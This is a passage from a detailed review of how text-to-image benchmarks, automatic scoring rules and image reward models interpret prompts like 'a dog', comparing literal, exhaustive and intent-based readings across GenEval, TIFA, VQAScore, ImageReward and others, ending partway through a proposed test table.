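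In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding the prompt from the raters. For prompts with exact numbers, such as "7 kangaroos", five people counted the objects in each image. The image was scored as correct only if their most common answer matched the number in the prompt. At least three of the five gave the same answer in over 96% of cases.

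The counts are reliable, but they don't show what the raters would accept. An image of three koalas fails the prompt "two koalas" because the scoring rule requires an exact match. Nobody asked the raters whether three koalas would be acceptable, so the results can't support the rule's assumption that "two" means exactly two.

For "no", "a few" and "many", the raters chose the description that best fit the image. For a prompt about books on a shelf, for example, the options would be no books, only a few books, or many books. The image was correct if the chosen description matched the prompt. The raters could therefore decide what counted as "many" without a numerical cutoff. According to Kajić and colleagues, raters use such words fairly consistently.

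But the raters could choose only one line, so an image with many books could not also count as showing a few, though strictly speaking it does. The word "only" in the middle option also states an upper limit that "a few" normally just suggests. The format therefore builds this implicature into the answers, much as the exact counts do for numbers.

The scores are now out of date. The best generator in 2024, DALL-E 3, was correct for 45% of the exact-number prompts and 49% of the approximate ones. Among prompts that described a single kind of object, all 12 generators did worst on those containing "no", and even DALL-E 3 consistently failed to produce a watermelon without seeds.

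The exact-number prompts use "one" or "1", never "a", so they don't test prompts like "a dog". Even for "one", counting can be stricter than a user would be. Some images meant to show one animal had a large one in front and several small ones far behind it. These images failed because the instructions were to count every animal, but a user who asked for one kangaroo might be happy with such an image.

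### Scoring against what the user meant

Raters who know what the user meant can also judge whether an image matches it. In *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 1,200 prompts with 4,690 possible interpretations. In "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green", "it" could be the bird or the butterfly. If the user means the bird, the image passes if the answer to "Is the bird green?" is yes. A question-answering model checked the images this way, and three people judged each image in a sample of 400.

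This removes the main practical obstacle to the intent account. But the intentions come from the benchmark rather than from people who needed a picture. The question also covers only the disputed detail, so an image with a green bird and no girl would apparently pass.

If a prompt has two equally likely interpretations, a generator that sees only the original prompt will match the user's stated intention only half the time, even if it always depicts one of them correctly. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore had a language model ask the user a clarifying question, or offer descriptions to choose from, before the image was made. This improved faithfulness to the user's intention by more than 11% on average.

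Of the 1,200 prompts, 355 leave a person's identity open, as in "doctor talking to a nurse". These prompts are general rather than ambiguous. A real user may have no preference about the doctor's sex, in which case the user has no intention on that point for the image to match.

### Unstated details and implicature

Raters care about details that prompts leave out, but most of these details are defaults rather than implicatures. People expect a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding because they know what happens at one. They don't have to compare the prompt with what else the user might have written, as they do when they take "a dog" to mean one dog.

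Objections to invented details come closer to implicature, since raters might reason that the user would have mentioned the elephants if they wanted them. But raters could also reject the elephants because they know the game doesn't involve any. The ratings don't show which reason raters had.

None of these rating studies isolates the inference from "a dog" to one dog. A study that did would need images that differ only in the number of dogs, and it would help to vary the prompt too. For example, one group of raters could see image B, which has two dogs, under "a dog", while another group sees it under "at least one dog". If only the first group marks it down, the wording is responsible, but if both groups mark it down equally, they probably just prefer pictures with one dog.

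Nayak and colleagues required raters to explain every score below 1, so the raters' comments might already include complaints about number. A rater who objected to a second groom would have noticed him without being asked how many there were. But people expect one groom at a Hindu wedding whatever the prompt says, so the complaint would not show that the rater objected because of the word "a".

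## Which reading benchmark scoring rules assume

An automatic benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a procedure that scores each image without a human rater. Its developers therefore have to write a rule that accepts or rejects the second dog in image B, and they often put that rule in an appendix without justifying it.

### At least one dog, but exactly two

GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind, has 553 prompts made from templates such as "a photo of a/an [OBJECT]". It uses an object detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around the things it recognises, to check that an image contains the objects named in its prompt. Other checks cover number, colour and position, and an image counts as correct only if it passes all the checks for its prompt.

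An appendix states that there is no upper limit on the number of objects except in the counting task. For "a photo of a book and a laptop", an image with three books and two laptops counts as correct. The counting task asks for two, three or four of an object, and the number found must match the prompt exactly.

GenEval therefore treats "a" as "at least one" and "two" as "exactly two". English-speaking children drew much the same distinction when asked about strawberries on a plate, but most adults in the Big Bird experiment rejected a card with too many kites. GenEval's rule for "a" is literal, but whether its rule for "two" is also literal or enforces an implicature depends on the unsettled dispute about number words.

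"A photo of a dog" fits GenEval's single-object template, and all four dog images should pass. The second dog and the cat make no difference, and the detector would presumably still recognise a dog with three legs. If the counting rule applied to "one dog", B would fail because it has two dogs. The other three would pass, since the detector doesn't count cats as dogs. GenEval has no such prompts because its counts start at two.

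GenEval may have had a technical reason for not setting an upper limit on the number of objects in every prompt. Its data for "a photo of a red bicycle" includes a count of 1, so it could have required exactly one bicycle. But the detector tends to report too many boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind. For the counting task, Ghosh and colleagues raised the minimum confidence for a box from 0.3 to 0.9, which improved agreement with human raters from 0.37 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance. If GenEval had set an upper limit on every prompt and used the lower threshold, it would presumably have failed some good images because the detector reported objects that weren't there.

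### An unused test of extra objects

To check the scores, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images, five per image. Two generators produced 800 images, and 400 came from a large collection of existing pictures. Raters listed every object they could see, then reported the number, colour and realism of each kind of object in the prompt. They also scored how well the image fitted the caption from 1 to 4.

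GenEval's scores matched the raters' judgments of whether an image was correct 83% of the time, and pairs of raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. The comparison apparently relies on the raters' counts, colours and positions. If so, it shows that the detector identifies roughly what people see, but not whether people would accept three books when the prompt asks for one.

A researcher could use the fit scores to test this by taking the prompts that name a single object and comparing images where raters counted one with images where they counted more, controlling for how realistic the objects looked. The lists of visible objects would allow a similar comparison for things the prompt doesn't mention, like the cat. If the study's 100 prompts were a representative sample, about 14 of them name a single object, which gives around 170 images. Nobody seems to have published this analysis.

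On the raters' form, a 4 meant that the image fully captured the caption's meaning, a 3 that it missed one of many elements, and a 2 that it missed several or most. None of the descriptions covers additions. If extra dogs made no difference to the scores, that omission might be the reason. But if they lowered the scores, that would be good evidence that people object to them, because the raters would have marked images down for something the form didn't cover.

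### Why the scores fell below human judgment

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the original benchmark still worked. They collected 23,226 new annotations of images from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged, yes or no, whether each image matched the prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed. The table gives the percentage of images judged correct for five of the generators. Its last column covers images made from expanded prompts, to which a language model had added detail.

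| Generator | GenEval's own score | Human score | Human score with expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | Not tested |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval scores Gemini 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues also conclude that the benchmark is saturated, since the best generators now get nearly every prompt right and it barely distinguishes between them.

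The gap between human and automatic scores could come from detector errors or from raters who read the prompts differently than the scoring rule assumes. GenEval's tolerance of extra objects can't be the cause, because if raters objected to a second dog that GenEval counts as correct, the human scores would be lower than the automatic ones, and for the newer generators they are higher.

Some of the gap clearly comes from the detector. Its training photographs usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them, and it failed to find the dining table in an image from a newer generator. It also labelled a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird. People recognised both objects in the same images.

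Other cases are closer to differences in how the prompt is read. GenEval works out positions from the boxes, so it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much. The raters' instructions were more flexible, allowing "above" to mean higher in either the scene or the picture. Kamath and colleagues report the gap for each generator, but not how much of it each cause explains.

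They call the growing gap "benchmark drift" and attribute it to newer images looking less like the ones the detector learned from. This is probably part of the explanation, but the gap would have grown even if the detector had stayed equally reliable. Suppose GenEval misjudges 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones, in line with its 83% agreement in the original study. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the predicted score is 45.0, close to the actual 44.8. Gemini makes so few incorrect images that almost all the errors lower its score. Its predicted score is 78.4, which accounts for about 15 points of the 17.7-point gap.

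The new form also affects how image D is scored. One of its worked examples has the prompt "Two dogs" and an image in which one of the dogs has two faces. The correct answers given are that the image matches the prompt and that its quality is poor. By analogy, a dog with a missing leg also matches the prompt, and any objection belongs under quality. None of the worked examples includes an image with one object too many.

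### Expanding the prompt first

Prompt expansion raised the human score for every generator tested with it, and Flux.1-dev gained 22 points. How to interpret these gains depends on which prompt the raters saw. Kamath and colleagues write that only the generator receives the expanded prompt, and that all their evaluation methods compare the image with the original. The prompts in the raters' instructions are also short. The human raters therefore most likely saw the short version, though the paper doesn't state this outright.

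If so, raters were accepting images with many details that their prompt didn't mention. In one sample expansion, "a photo of two backpacks" becomes a description of a black backpack and a navy one, with zips, on a wooden floor. Raters said yes to about 95% or more of the images from each of four of the six generators tested with expansion. They can't have been applying the exhaustive reading to details like floors and zips, though a yes/no form would hide mild disapproval.

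The expansions also turn unstated expectations into explicit instructions. "A photo of a dog right of a teddy bear" becomes a description of a single golden retriever that "stands on all fours". The backpack description adds that the scene focuses only on the two backpacks. A generator that follows the dog description literally will produce what a reader would expect under the pragmatic account, which is one dog with all its legs. This may explain some of the improvement, although spelling out each object and its position probably helps for simpler reasons.

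An expansion can also misread the prompt. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that mention something without calling for it to be visible in the scene, such as one about a woman at a station who imagines her dead friend arriving on the next train. They gave five generators the original prompts and two sets of expansions, one from Ideogram's software and one from Qwen-Image's. When the prompt negated the thing, placed it in someone's mind or used it in a figure of speech, Ideogram's expansions removed 58% of the cases in which it wrongly appeared, and Qwen-Image's removed 21%.

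The benefit came mainly from deleting the word for the imagined thing, which Ideogram's software did in 41% of prompts of this type and Qwen-Image's never did. Both did badly with hidden objects, such as biscuits in a closed jar. They kept the object in nearly every expanded prompt and described it as visible in about half. With Qwen-Image's expansions, all five generators showed hidden objects more often than with the original prompts.

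### Turning a prompt into questions

Detectors recognise only a fixed list of objects, so many newer benchmarks use models that answer questions about images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, developed a method that works on any prompt. For "A red colored dog", one of their own examples, it goes as follows:

1. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt, here "dog" and "red".
2. It assigns each element to a category, such as animal, colour or counting.
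3. It writes questions about each element. For "dog", these are "is this a dog?" and "what animal is in the picture?", with dog, cat, bird and fish as the options. For "red", they are "is the dog red?" and "what color is the dog?"
4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the software discards any on which the two models disagree.
5. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share it gets right.

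A picture of one red dog scores 4 out of 4, and a black dog scores 2 out of 4. Two red dogs should also score 4 out of 4, because the counting line in the worked example is blank and no question covers the number of dogs. For "A photo of three dogs", the questions include whether there are three dogs and how many there are. The red dog example is one of 15 that Hu and colleagues wrote for the language model to imitate, and from it the model learns not to write a counting question for "a".

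An image of a red dog with a cat might lose a point by accident. If asked what animal is in the picture, the vision-language model could answer "cat". The question was meant to confirm that there is a dog, and the cat can affect the answer only because the question is worded as if there were one kind of animal.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) fixed a different fault, which is that models sometimes answer that there is no motorcycle in the picture and then that the motorcycle is blue. Its method asks whether the dog is red only if the model has answered that there is a dog. Each question covers one fact and none is repeated, so the red dog gets two questions, one about whether there is a dog and one about whether it is red.

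Cho and colleagues require the questions to cover "All contents of the prompt, and only the contents of the prompt". They tested this by comparing the questions with lists of elements that people had drawn up from the same prompts, and counted a question as an error if it matched nothing on the list. "Is there only one dog?" would be an error unless the people making the list had treated "one" as part of what "a dog" says. The rule is meant to stop the language model from inventing requirements, but it also excludes anything the prompt implies without stating.

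A list of questions drawn only from the prompt's words consists almost entirely of checks that something is present. An extra object can change the score only if a question concerns it, for example because the prompt includes a number or a question about animals is badly worded. Developers could add "Is there only one dog?", but someone would have to decide which unstated expectations deserve a question.

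Hu and colleagues validated their scores against 1,600 human ratings of 800 images and found a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. They had told the raters to choose a score from 1 to 5 based on how many elements of the prompt were missing or misrepresented, so the raters were doing roughly what the software does. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the software finds missing elements, but very weak evidence that people care only about missing elements.

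### Atoms and the word "a"

Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 harder prompts for GenEval 2 and scored the resulting images with a method they call Soft-TIFA. Each prompt has 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, numbers and relations that can be checked separately. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms. The words "a" and "and" don't count, so "a pink pig" has two.

Soft-TIFA uses one question per atom and records the probability that the vision-language model assigns to the right answer. Suppose that, for the red dog, the probability is 0.95 for the dog being present and 0.40 for its being red. The ordinary average is 0.68, which estimates how much of the prompt the image gets right. The geometric mean, √(0.95 × 0.40), is 0.62. It falls towards zero if any one probability does, so it is a better guide to whether the whole image is correct. In a published example with four bicycles and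 three cows, the probabilities were near 0 for the two numbers, which the image got wrong, and near 1 for the other five atoms. The ordinary average was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

Human raters had a box to mark for "a", although the automatic score has no question about it. In the sample form, whose prompt includes a green koala, raters mark "a", "green" and "koala" separately, while "and" has no box. A rater who saw two koalas could therefore have marked "a" as wrong. Those answers, if Kamath and colleagues recorded them, would be direct evidence about image B, but the published results group the atoms into objects, attributes, counts, positions and verbs.

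### One question for the whole prompt

VQAScore, which Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the whole prompt into a single question for a vision-language model. For the red dog, the question is "Does this image show a red colored dog? Answer in one word, Yes or No." The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes".

This rule doesn't specify a reading. An image of two red dogs might score 0.95 with a model that applies the literal reading of the prompt and 0.60 with one that penalizes the second dog. Changing the model could therefore change the reading even if the benchmark's documentation stays the same.

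On GenEval 2, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA scored a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But GenEval 2's prompts combine explicit requirements, which suits a method that checks them one at a time.

Huang and colleagues give some evidence about what VQAScore rewards when a prompt mentions something that needn't be visible. They compared average scores for images that wrongly showed the thing, in a way that spoiled the scene, and images that rightly left it out:

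| Why the thing need not appear | Wrongly shown | Rightly left out |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt says there is none | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Someone only imagines or believes in it | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| It is part of a figure of speech | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| It is hidden from view | 0.74 | 0.59 |

VQAScore handles plain negation well but tends to give lower scores to images that leave out a friend who exists only in someone's imagination. The average scores combine different prompts and generators, so they don't prove that the omission lowers the score. But they suggest that a single question about the whole prompt can still work like a check for whether each named thing is present when the prompt signals absence less directly than with "no".

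### Rules that penalise additions

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* calls scores based on requested elements a lower bound because they don't cover what the generator adds. It defines an object hallucination as any object in the image that isn't in the prompt, such as oranges when the prompt is "a bowl of apples" or a rider when it is "a horse". If the prompt's objects are listed by kind, the cat in image C counts as a hallucination under this definition, but the second dog in image B doesn't.

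Some recent benchmarks do penalise additions, but they differ in which ones they penalise. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) starts with a list of rules, such as five apples, and uses a language model to write a prompt that expresses them. One resulting prompt mentions "a large pink bear". If the rule behind it specified one bear, as seems likely, an image with two bears would fail, even though the prompt gives the number only as "a". The rule sets the intended number before the prompt is written, so in this respect the benchmark comes close to the intent account.

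Imag-Eval also has a test called Cohesiveness, which an image fails if any object has missing, extra or deformed parts that the prompt didn't request. The rule encodes a default inference that the prompt can cancel, so Image D fails, but the same picture would pass for "a dog with three legs". Human annotators agreed closely on this test, but automatic judges' agreement with people rarely exceeded 70%.

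In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) deduct points for unrequested objects, duplicated subjects, missing limbs and other faults. One language model writes a list of requirements worth up to 10 points each, with penalties of up to 10 points, and a second model decides which apply. In an example about a car-shaped mailbox, the image earned 44 of 54 possible points but lost 17 in penalties, including 5 for unrequested items, for a final score of (44 − 17)/54, or 50%.

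Penalising additions makes more sense here than it would for the dog prompt. The 48 prompts are long descriptions of real photographs, so a reader can reasonably expect them to mention anything important. The second model also receives the original photograph, which provides evidence beyond the prompt of what belongs in the scene.

*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) has the strictest rule, for a task based on arithmetic. One model describes the generated image, and another compares the description with the expected answer. The image fails if it shows the wrong number of objects or any extra type of object. This rule assumes the exhaustive reading, which suits the task because the objects in the picture are the answer to a sum.

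Applied to "a photo of a dog", with one dog as the expected answer where a rule needs a number, these rules should give the following results:

| Scoring rule | A: one dog | B: two dogs | C: dog and cat | D: three legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, single object | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GenEval's counting rule | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
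| Imag-Eval | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Rubric by Abdoli and colleagues | Full score | Probably loses points | Loses points | Loses points |
| Arithmetic task | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Image A scores well under every rule, so testing a generator that always produced one ordinary dog would not show which reading a benchmark uses. Only the other three images score differently depending on the rule.

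### True captions against false ones

In another family of tests, a model matches pictures with captions. These tests evaluate the models that do the scoring rather than the generators. In Winoground, published in 2022, each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. For example, an item might contrast a dog chasing a cat with a cat chasing a dog. A model that only recognises dogs and cats can't solve it, because both pictures contain both animals.

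SugarCrepe, from 2023, pairs each image with a true caption and a false one made by replacing, swapping or adding something in the true one. For a picture of a dog on a sofa, the false caption might put the dog under the sofa or add a cat that isn't there.

Both tests assume that one caption is right and the other wrong. But Anuj Diwan and colleagues found in 2022 that some Winoground items have more than one valid answer, so a model can lose a point for a defensible choice. Removing such items makes the test fairer, but it still measures only whether a model can tell true captions from false ones.

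A test of whether a model infers one dog from "a dog" needs two captions that are both true of the image. These could be "a dog" and "two dogs" for image B, or "a dog" and "a dog and a cat" for image C. The shorter caption in each pair says less than it could, like Mr Caveman's "some of the carrots". A model that scored captions only on literal truth could get every unambiguous item in Winoground and SugarCrepe right and still give "a dog" and "two dogs" the same score for image B.

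## What reward models learn from human choices

A developer who writes a scoring rule decides how it treats the second dog in image B, but nobody decides this for a reward model, which learns from people's choices between images. If people prefer one dog to two when the prompt says "a dog", the model may learn the same preference. Their preferences depend partly on the instructions they are given, which differ a good deal among four widely used reward models: ImageReward, HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore.

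### What the raters were told

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which produced about 137,000 pairs. Their detailed guidelines define alignment as "the generated image should match the text entered by the user" and give two examples of failure. In one, the image lacks the cat that the prompt asks for. In the other, the prompt describes a little girl at a sewing machine and the image shows many little girls. By the same standard, image B, which shows two dogs, is misaligned with "a photo of a dog", though less obviously than the image of many girls is with its prompt.

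The guidelines don't cover an extra object of a different kind, like the cat in image C. An image gets the top alignment score of 7 if it matches the text almost perfectly, "including all objects described in the text" and their properties, and C seems to qualify.

Annotators judge unstated details under a separate heading, fidelity. For example, Spider-Man should have two legs, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should eat noodles with utensils. Image D would presumably lose points for fidelity too. But the annotators then combine everything into one ranking, and the reward model learns only from that ranking, which doesn't separate fidelity faults from alignment faults.

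When these criteria conflict, the guidelines usually put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of alignment. For close decisions, they suggest that annotators ask themselves which image they would prefer to receive. For confusing prompts, they tell annotators to infer what the user intended. Both are closer to the intent account than to the literal one.

For *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Their guidance named alignment and image quality as the main aspects but did not define alignment. Annotators were to rank a clearly more attractive image higher even if the other matched the prompt better, and to give alignment more weight only when the two were about equally appealing. For a prompt about a cat with two horns, for example, a cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurry,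 badly formed image. The guidance does not mention unrequested objects or details the prompt leaves open.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) lists its criteria as "aesthetics, semantic similarity to the prompt, and overall coherence" and sets no fixed standard. An annotator could decide that an unrequested cat makes an image less similar to the prompt, but the criteria don't require that judgment.

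PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of 584,000 choices. According to Wu and colleagues, the choices came from users of a web application, who also wrote the prompts. People who write their own prompts presumably know what they want, so their choices should be closer to the intent account than those of hired annotators. Some of HPSv3's data similarly records which images users of the generator Midjourney selected. But a user who wanted one dog may still pick a prettier picture of two, and the data would show only the choice, not the reason for it.

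Translation may also have affected the results. The annotators for ImageReward saw machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, and the guidance for HPSv2 also includes a warning about translation errors. Mandarin has no article like "a", so a translation of "a dog" usually contains the word for "one" or gives no number. Some annotators may therefore have judged images against something closer to "one dog". The experiments with English-speaking children suggest that this difference matters, since the children accepted two objects for "a" far more often than for "one".

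### Why choices may not reveal the reading

Even if raters prefer one dog, the reward model may not learn that preference. Suppose 3% of the images for "a dog" show two dogs and the rest show one. A random pair then contrasts one dog with two about 5.8% of the time (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). Suppose also that raters choose the single dog in 75% of those pairs.

On pairs that contrast one dog with two, a model that ignores the number of dogs predicts 50% for each image and has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). A model that has learned the preference predicts 75% for the preferred image and has an average loss of 0.56 nats. Learning the preference therefore reduces the loss by 0.13 nats on these pairs, but by only 0.008 nats per pair over the whole dataset.

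A reward model gains much more from learning about differences in beauty than about number. If every pair contains a prettier image and raters choose it 70% of the time, learning to recognise it reduces the model's loss by 0.08 nats per pair, about eleven times the reduction from number. The HPSv2 guidance would weaken the signal about number further, because raters are instructed to put clear differences in beauty first.

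Developers can also remove mild preferences when they filter choices. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair and trained HPSv3 only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. Suppose this means that all nine of nine annotators must agree, and that each independently has a 75% chance of choosing one dog over two. Only about 7.5% of the pairs that contrast one dog with two would survive. If one image in each pair were prettier and each annotator had a 95% chance of choosing it, 63% of the pairs would survive. The filter would make the dog examples clearer, since nearly all the surviving pairs would favour one dog, but few would remain.

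The main counterargument is that the pattern extends beyond dogs. People probably expect one cup for "a cup" and one bridge for "a bridge", and a model that represents number in general can learn from thousands of nouns at once. Suppose that 100,000 pairs in a dataset of a million have prompts like these. At the same rates, about 5,800 pairs would contrast one object with two, and raters would choose the single object in about 4,350 of them. If raters had no preference, they would choose it in about 2,900, give or take about 40, so anyone who checked the data would find overwhelming evidence of a preference.

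This shows that the data could contain enough evidence, but a model still has to learn from it. Real datasets are less varied than the example assumes. In Pick-a-Pic, prompts that appear more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the records. Only 413 of ImageReward's prompts are mainly about animals, and the collection they come from contains many artists' names and style words. Xu and colleagues found that their model quickly began to overfit, matching its training examples so closely that it did worse on new ones. They had to freeze part of the model, which may have made weak patterns harder to learn.

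*AutoRubric-T2I* offers some evidence about which patterns in people's choices are easy to find. A language model explained the choices and turned the explanations into rules, and a statistical procedure kept and weighted the rules that best predicted 256 choices. In one set of rules learned from HPSv3's data, the highest-weighted rule (1.52) was about realistic lighting, colour and atmosphere, while a rule about including every requested object had a weight of 0.50. Another rule (0.76) put composition and atmosphere ahead of details such as object counts when one image was much more beautiful.

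No rule in that set explicitly penalises unrequested objects, nor does any rule learned from Pick-a-Pic with the same judge model. This is only weak evidence that people don't mind unrequested objects, because the sample was small. Even if all 256 prompts had been like "a dog", only about 15 pairs would have contrasted one object with two.

More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether a reward model responds to the word "a" or just scores pictures with a single subject higher regardless of the prompt, because people rarely write prompts like "at least one dog".

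### One image, two prompts

Su and colleagues tested whether reward models can tell a true description of an image from a false one. The usual test of a reward model uses two images and one prompt, so a model can often succeed by choosing the prettier image. They instead gave the model one image and two prompts, only one of which describes the image correctly. The model passes if it scores the correct prompt higher, and the image's beauty can't decide the result because the image is the same both times.

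These items are built from existing tests, including Winoground and SugarCrepe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would get 50%. The last column is for a vision-language model without preference training, whose score is its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture is a good image of the prompt.

| Test | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
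|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe, added content | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| WhatsUp, positions | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| CVBench, spatial relations | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 89.2 |
| CVBench, counting | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| CountBench, counting up to ten | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 |
| Human choices (usual test) | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 56.6 |

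The three older reward models are close to chance on Winoground, on both position tests and on one of the counting tests. HPSv3 does better on most tests but scores well below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues treat as its base model. HPSv3 trails by 16.6 points on Winoground and 18.5 on SugarCrepe's added-content items, but is about 10 points better at predicting human choices. Preference training seems to have made the model worse at matching words to pictures.

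Ma and colleagues name Qwen2-VL as the base of HPSv3, so part of the gap may come from comparing different versions. But Su and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models themselves. After training on ImageReward's pairs, the average score across the same-image tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-2B, a smaller model, and from 76.1% to 69.4% for a model from a different family.

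In the added-content items, the false prompt mentions something that the image lacks. HPSv3 gets about a fifth of these items wrong, so it often fails to detect that requested content is missing. The items don't test for the fault in Image C, which shows something the prompt didn't request.

The same-image test can also mislead, because it compares an image's scores under two prompts, while ordinary training compares images only under the same prompt and doesn't determine how scores should compare across prompts. A model could score every image two points higher under "a dog on a sofa" than under "a dog under a sofa" without increasing its training loss. It might then score a picture of a dog under a sofa higher with the wrong prompt, even if it could rank images correctly under each prompt. Some of the errors in the table may come from such offsets.

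### Adding pairs that share an image

To fix this problem, Su and colleagues added about 37,000 new pairs, called CrossPairs, to about 120,000 of ImageReward's ordinary pairs. Each CrossPair has one image and two different prompts. The false prompts swap the properties of two objects, reverse a spatial relation or change a count by one.

The reason this helps is easiest to see if we split the score into two parts:

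r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c),

where a(x) is the average score of image x over all prompts and m(x,c) is the part that depends on how the image and prompt go together. For an ordinary pair, the difference in scores is

[a(x1) − a(x2)] + [m(x1,c) − m(x2,c)],

so training can reduce the loss just by changing a, which includes the image's general attractiveness. When both prompts share an image, a(x) cancels and leaves m(x,c1) − m(x,c2). The model can then improve only by getting better at matching prompts to the image, or by shifting its scores for whole prompts.

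With the new pairs, Qwen3-2B averaged 85.3% on the same-image tests, almost the same as before preference training. The pairs didn't change how well it predicted human choices, which stayed at 66.3%. Accuracy on CVBench rose from 59.0% to 71.7% for counting but fell from 78.9% to 74.5% for spatial relations. Other remedies worked less well. Updating fewer of the model's parameters helped only slightly, and averaging its parameters with those of the original model didn't help. Training the probability of "Yes" directly preserved most of the model's ability to match words to pictures, but made its predictions of human choices about 2 points worse.

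The improvement also appears when two images share a prompt, where offsets between prompts can't affect the comparison. On pairs of generated images that people had labelled for alignment, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% overall and from 66.1% to 75.0% for counting. When the repaired model chose the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of its choices passed GenEval, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3. GenEval accepts extra objects outside its counting task, so this doesn't show that the model would reject image B.

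The new counting pairs teach the model to treat numbers as exact. If a photograph shows three dogs, "two dogs" can serve as the false prompt, even though it would be true if "two" meant "at least two". But none of the changes contrasts "a dog" with "two dogs", so they don't directly teach the model how to read "a".

Some reward models match words to pictures too poorly to be called "literal" or "pragmatic". The guidelines for ImageReward count extra girls as a fault, but the model trained on the resulting rankings scored only 55.6% and 63.4% on the two counting tests. Its 96.1% on added content shows that it does respond to the things a prompt names. Its behaviour is probably closer to checking that those things are present, combined with a general preference for some pictures over others, than to either reading. The distinction is more useful for HPSv3 and the repaired model, although HPSv3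 is still weak on one of the counting tests.

### Training on unstated expectations

Developers can also deliberately train a reward model on unstated details. Chang and Chen did this in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (July 2026), using images from CulturalFrames, whose raters had checked both stated and unstated details. They paired images with the same prompt, treated the one with the higher human score as preferred, and removed the roughly 9% of pairs whose scores were close. This left 3,323 pairs, of which they used about 15% for testing.

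The researchers started from a vision-language model with 4.2 billion parameters and trained it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They paired every prompt with the same instruction, which was to assess the prompt's "expected implicit cultural context" as well as its explicit content, and to penalise stereotypes and elements that don't belong. The instruction listed areas such as family life, greetings and religious practices. They also added a component that uses an early representation of the image just before scoring, because small details such as utensils can get lost in later processing.

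The model ranked 83.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, 72.5% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for PickScore. Without the instruction at test time, accuracy fell to 74.7%. This drop may overstate the instruction's value, because the model had always seen it during training and may have come to depend on it. Without the extra image component, accuracy was 81.1%.

These results are promising, but they don't establish that the model learned the pragmatic reading. The pairs include both faults in stated details, such as an image without the church the prompt asks for, and faults in unstated ones, such as badly drawn taiko drums. Chang and Chen report one accuracy figure for all the pairs, so the improvement could come largely from checking images better against what the prompt says. Separate accuracy for pairs that differ only in unstated details would be much more informative.

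The comparison also favours their model in some ways. Only their model trained on pairs from the same source as the test. CulturalFrames has up to four images per prompt, so the same image can appear in several pairs. If the researchers divided the data by pair rather than by prompt, the model may have seen some of the test images during training. Chang and Chen acknowledge that, with the close cases removed, the results may not carry over to images on which people disagree.

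Even if the model learned to expect the right drums, it would have learned a default, not the inference from "a drum" to a single drum.

### A test that would separate the readings

To test that inference, researchers could edit photographs to make pairs that differ only in the number of dogs. They should remove a dog from some photographs and add one to others, so that traces of editing don't always appear in the image with fewer dogs. Raters or a reward model would then compare the two images in each pair for the prompts "a dog", "one dog" and "at least one dog".

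The table shows which image should do better under each prompt, depending on what determines the response:

| Basis of the response | "a dog" | "one dog" | "at least one dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
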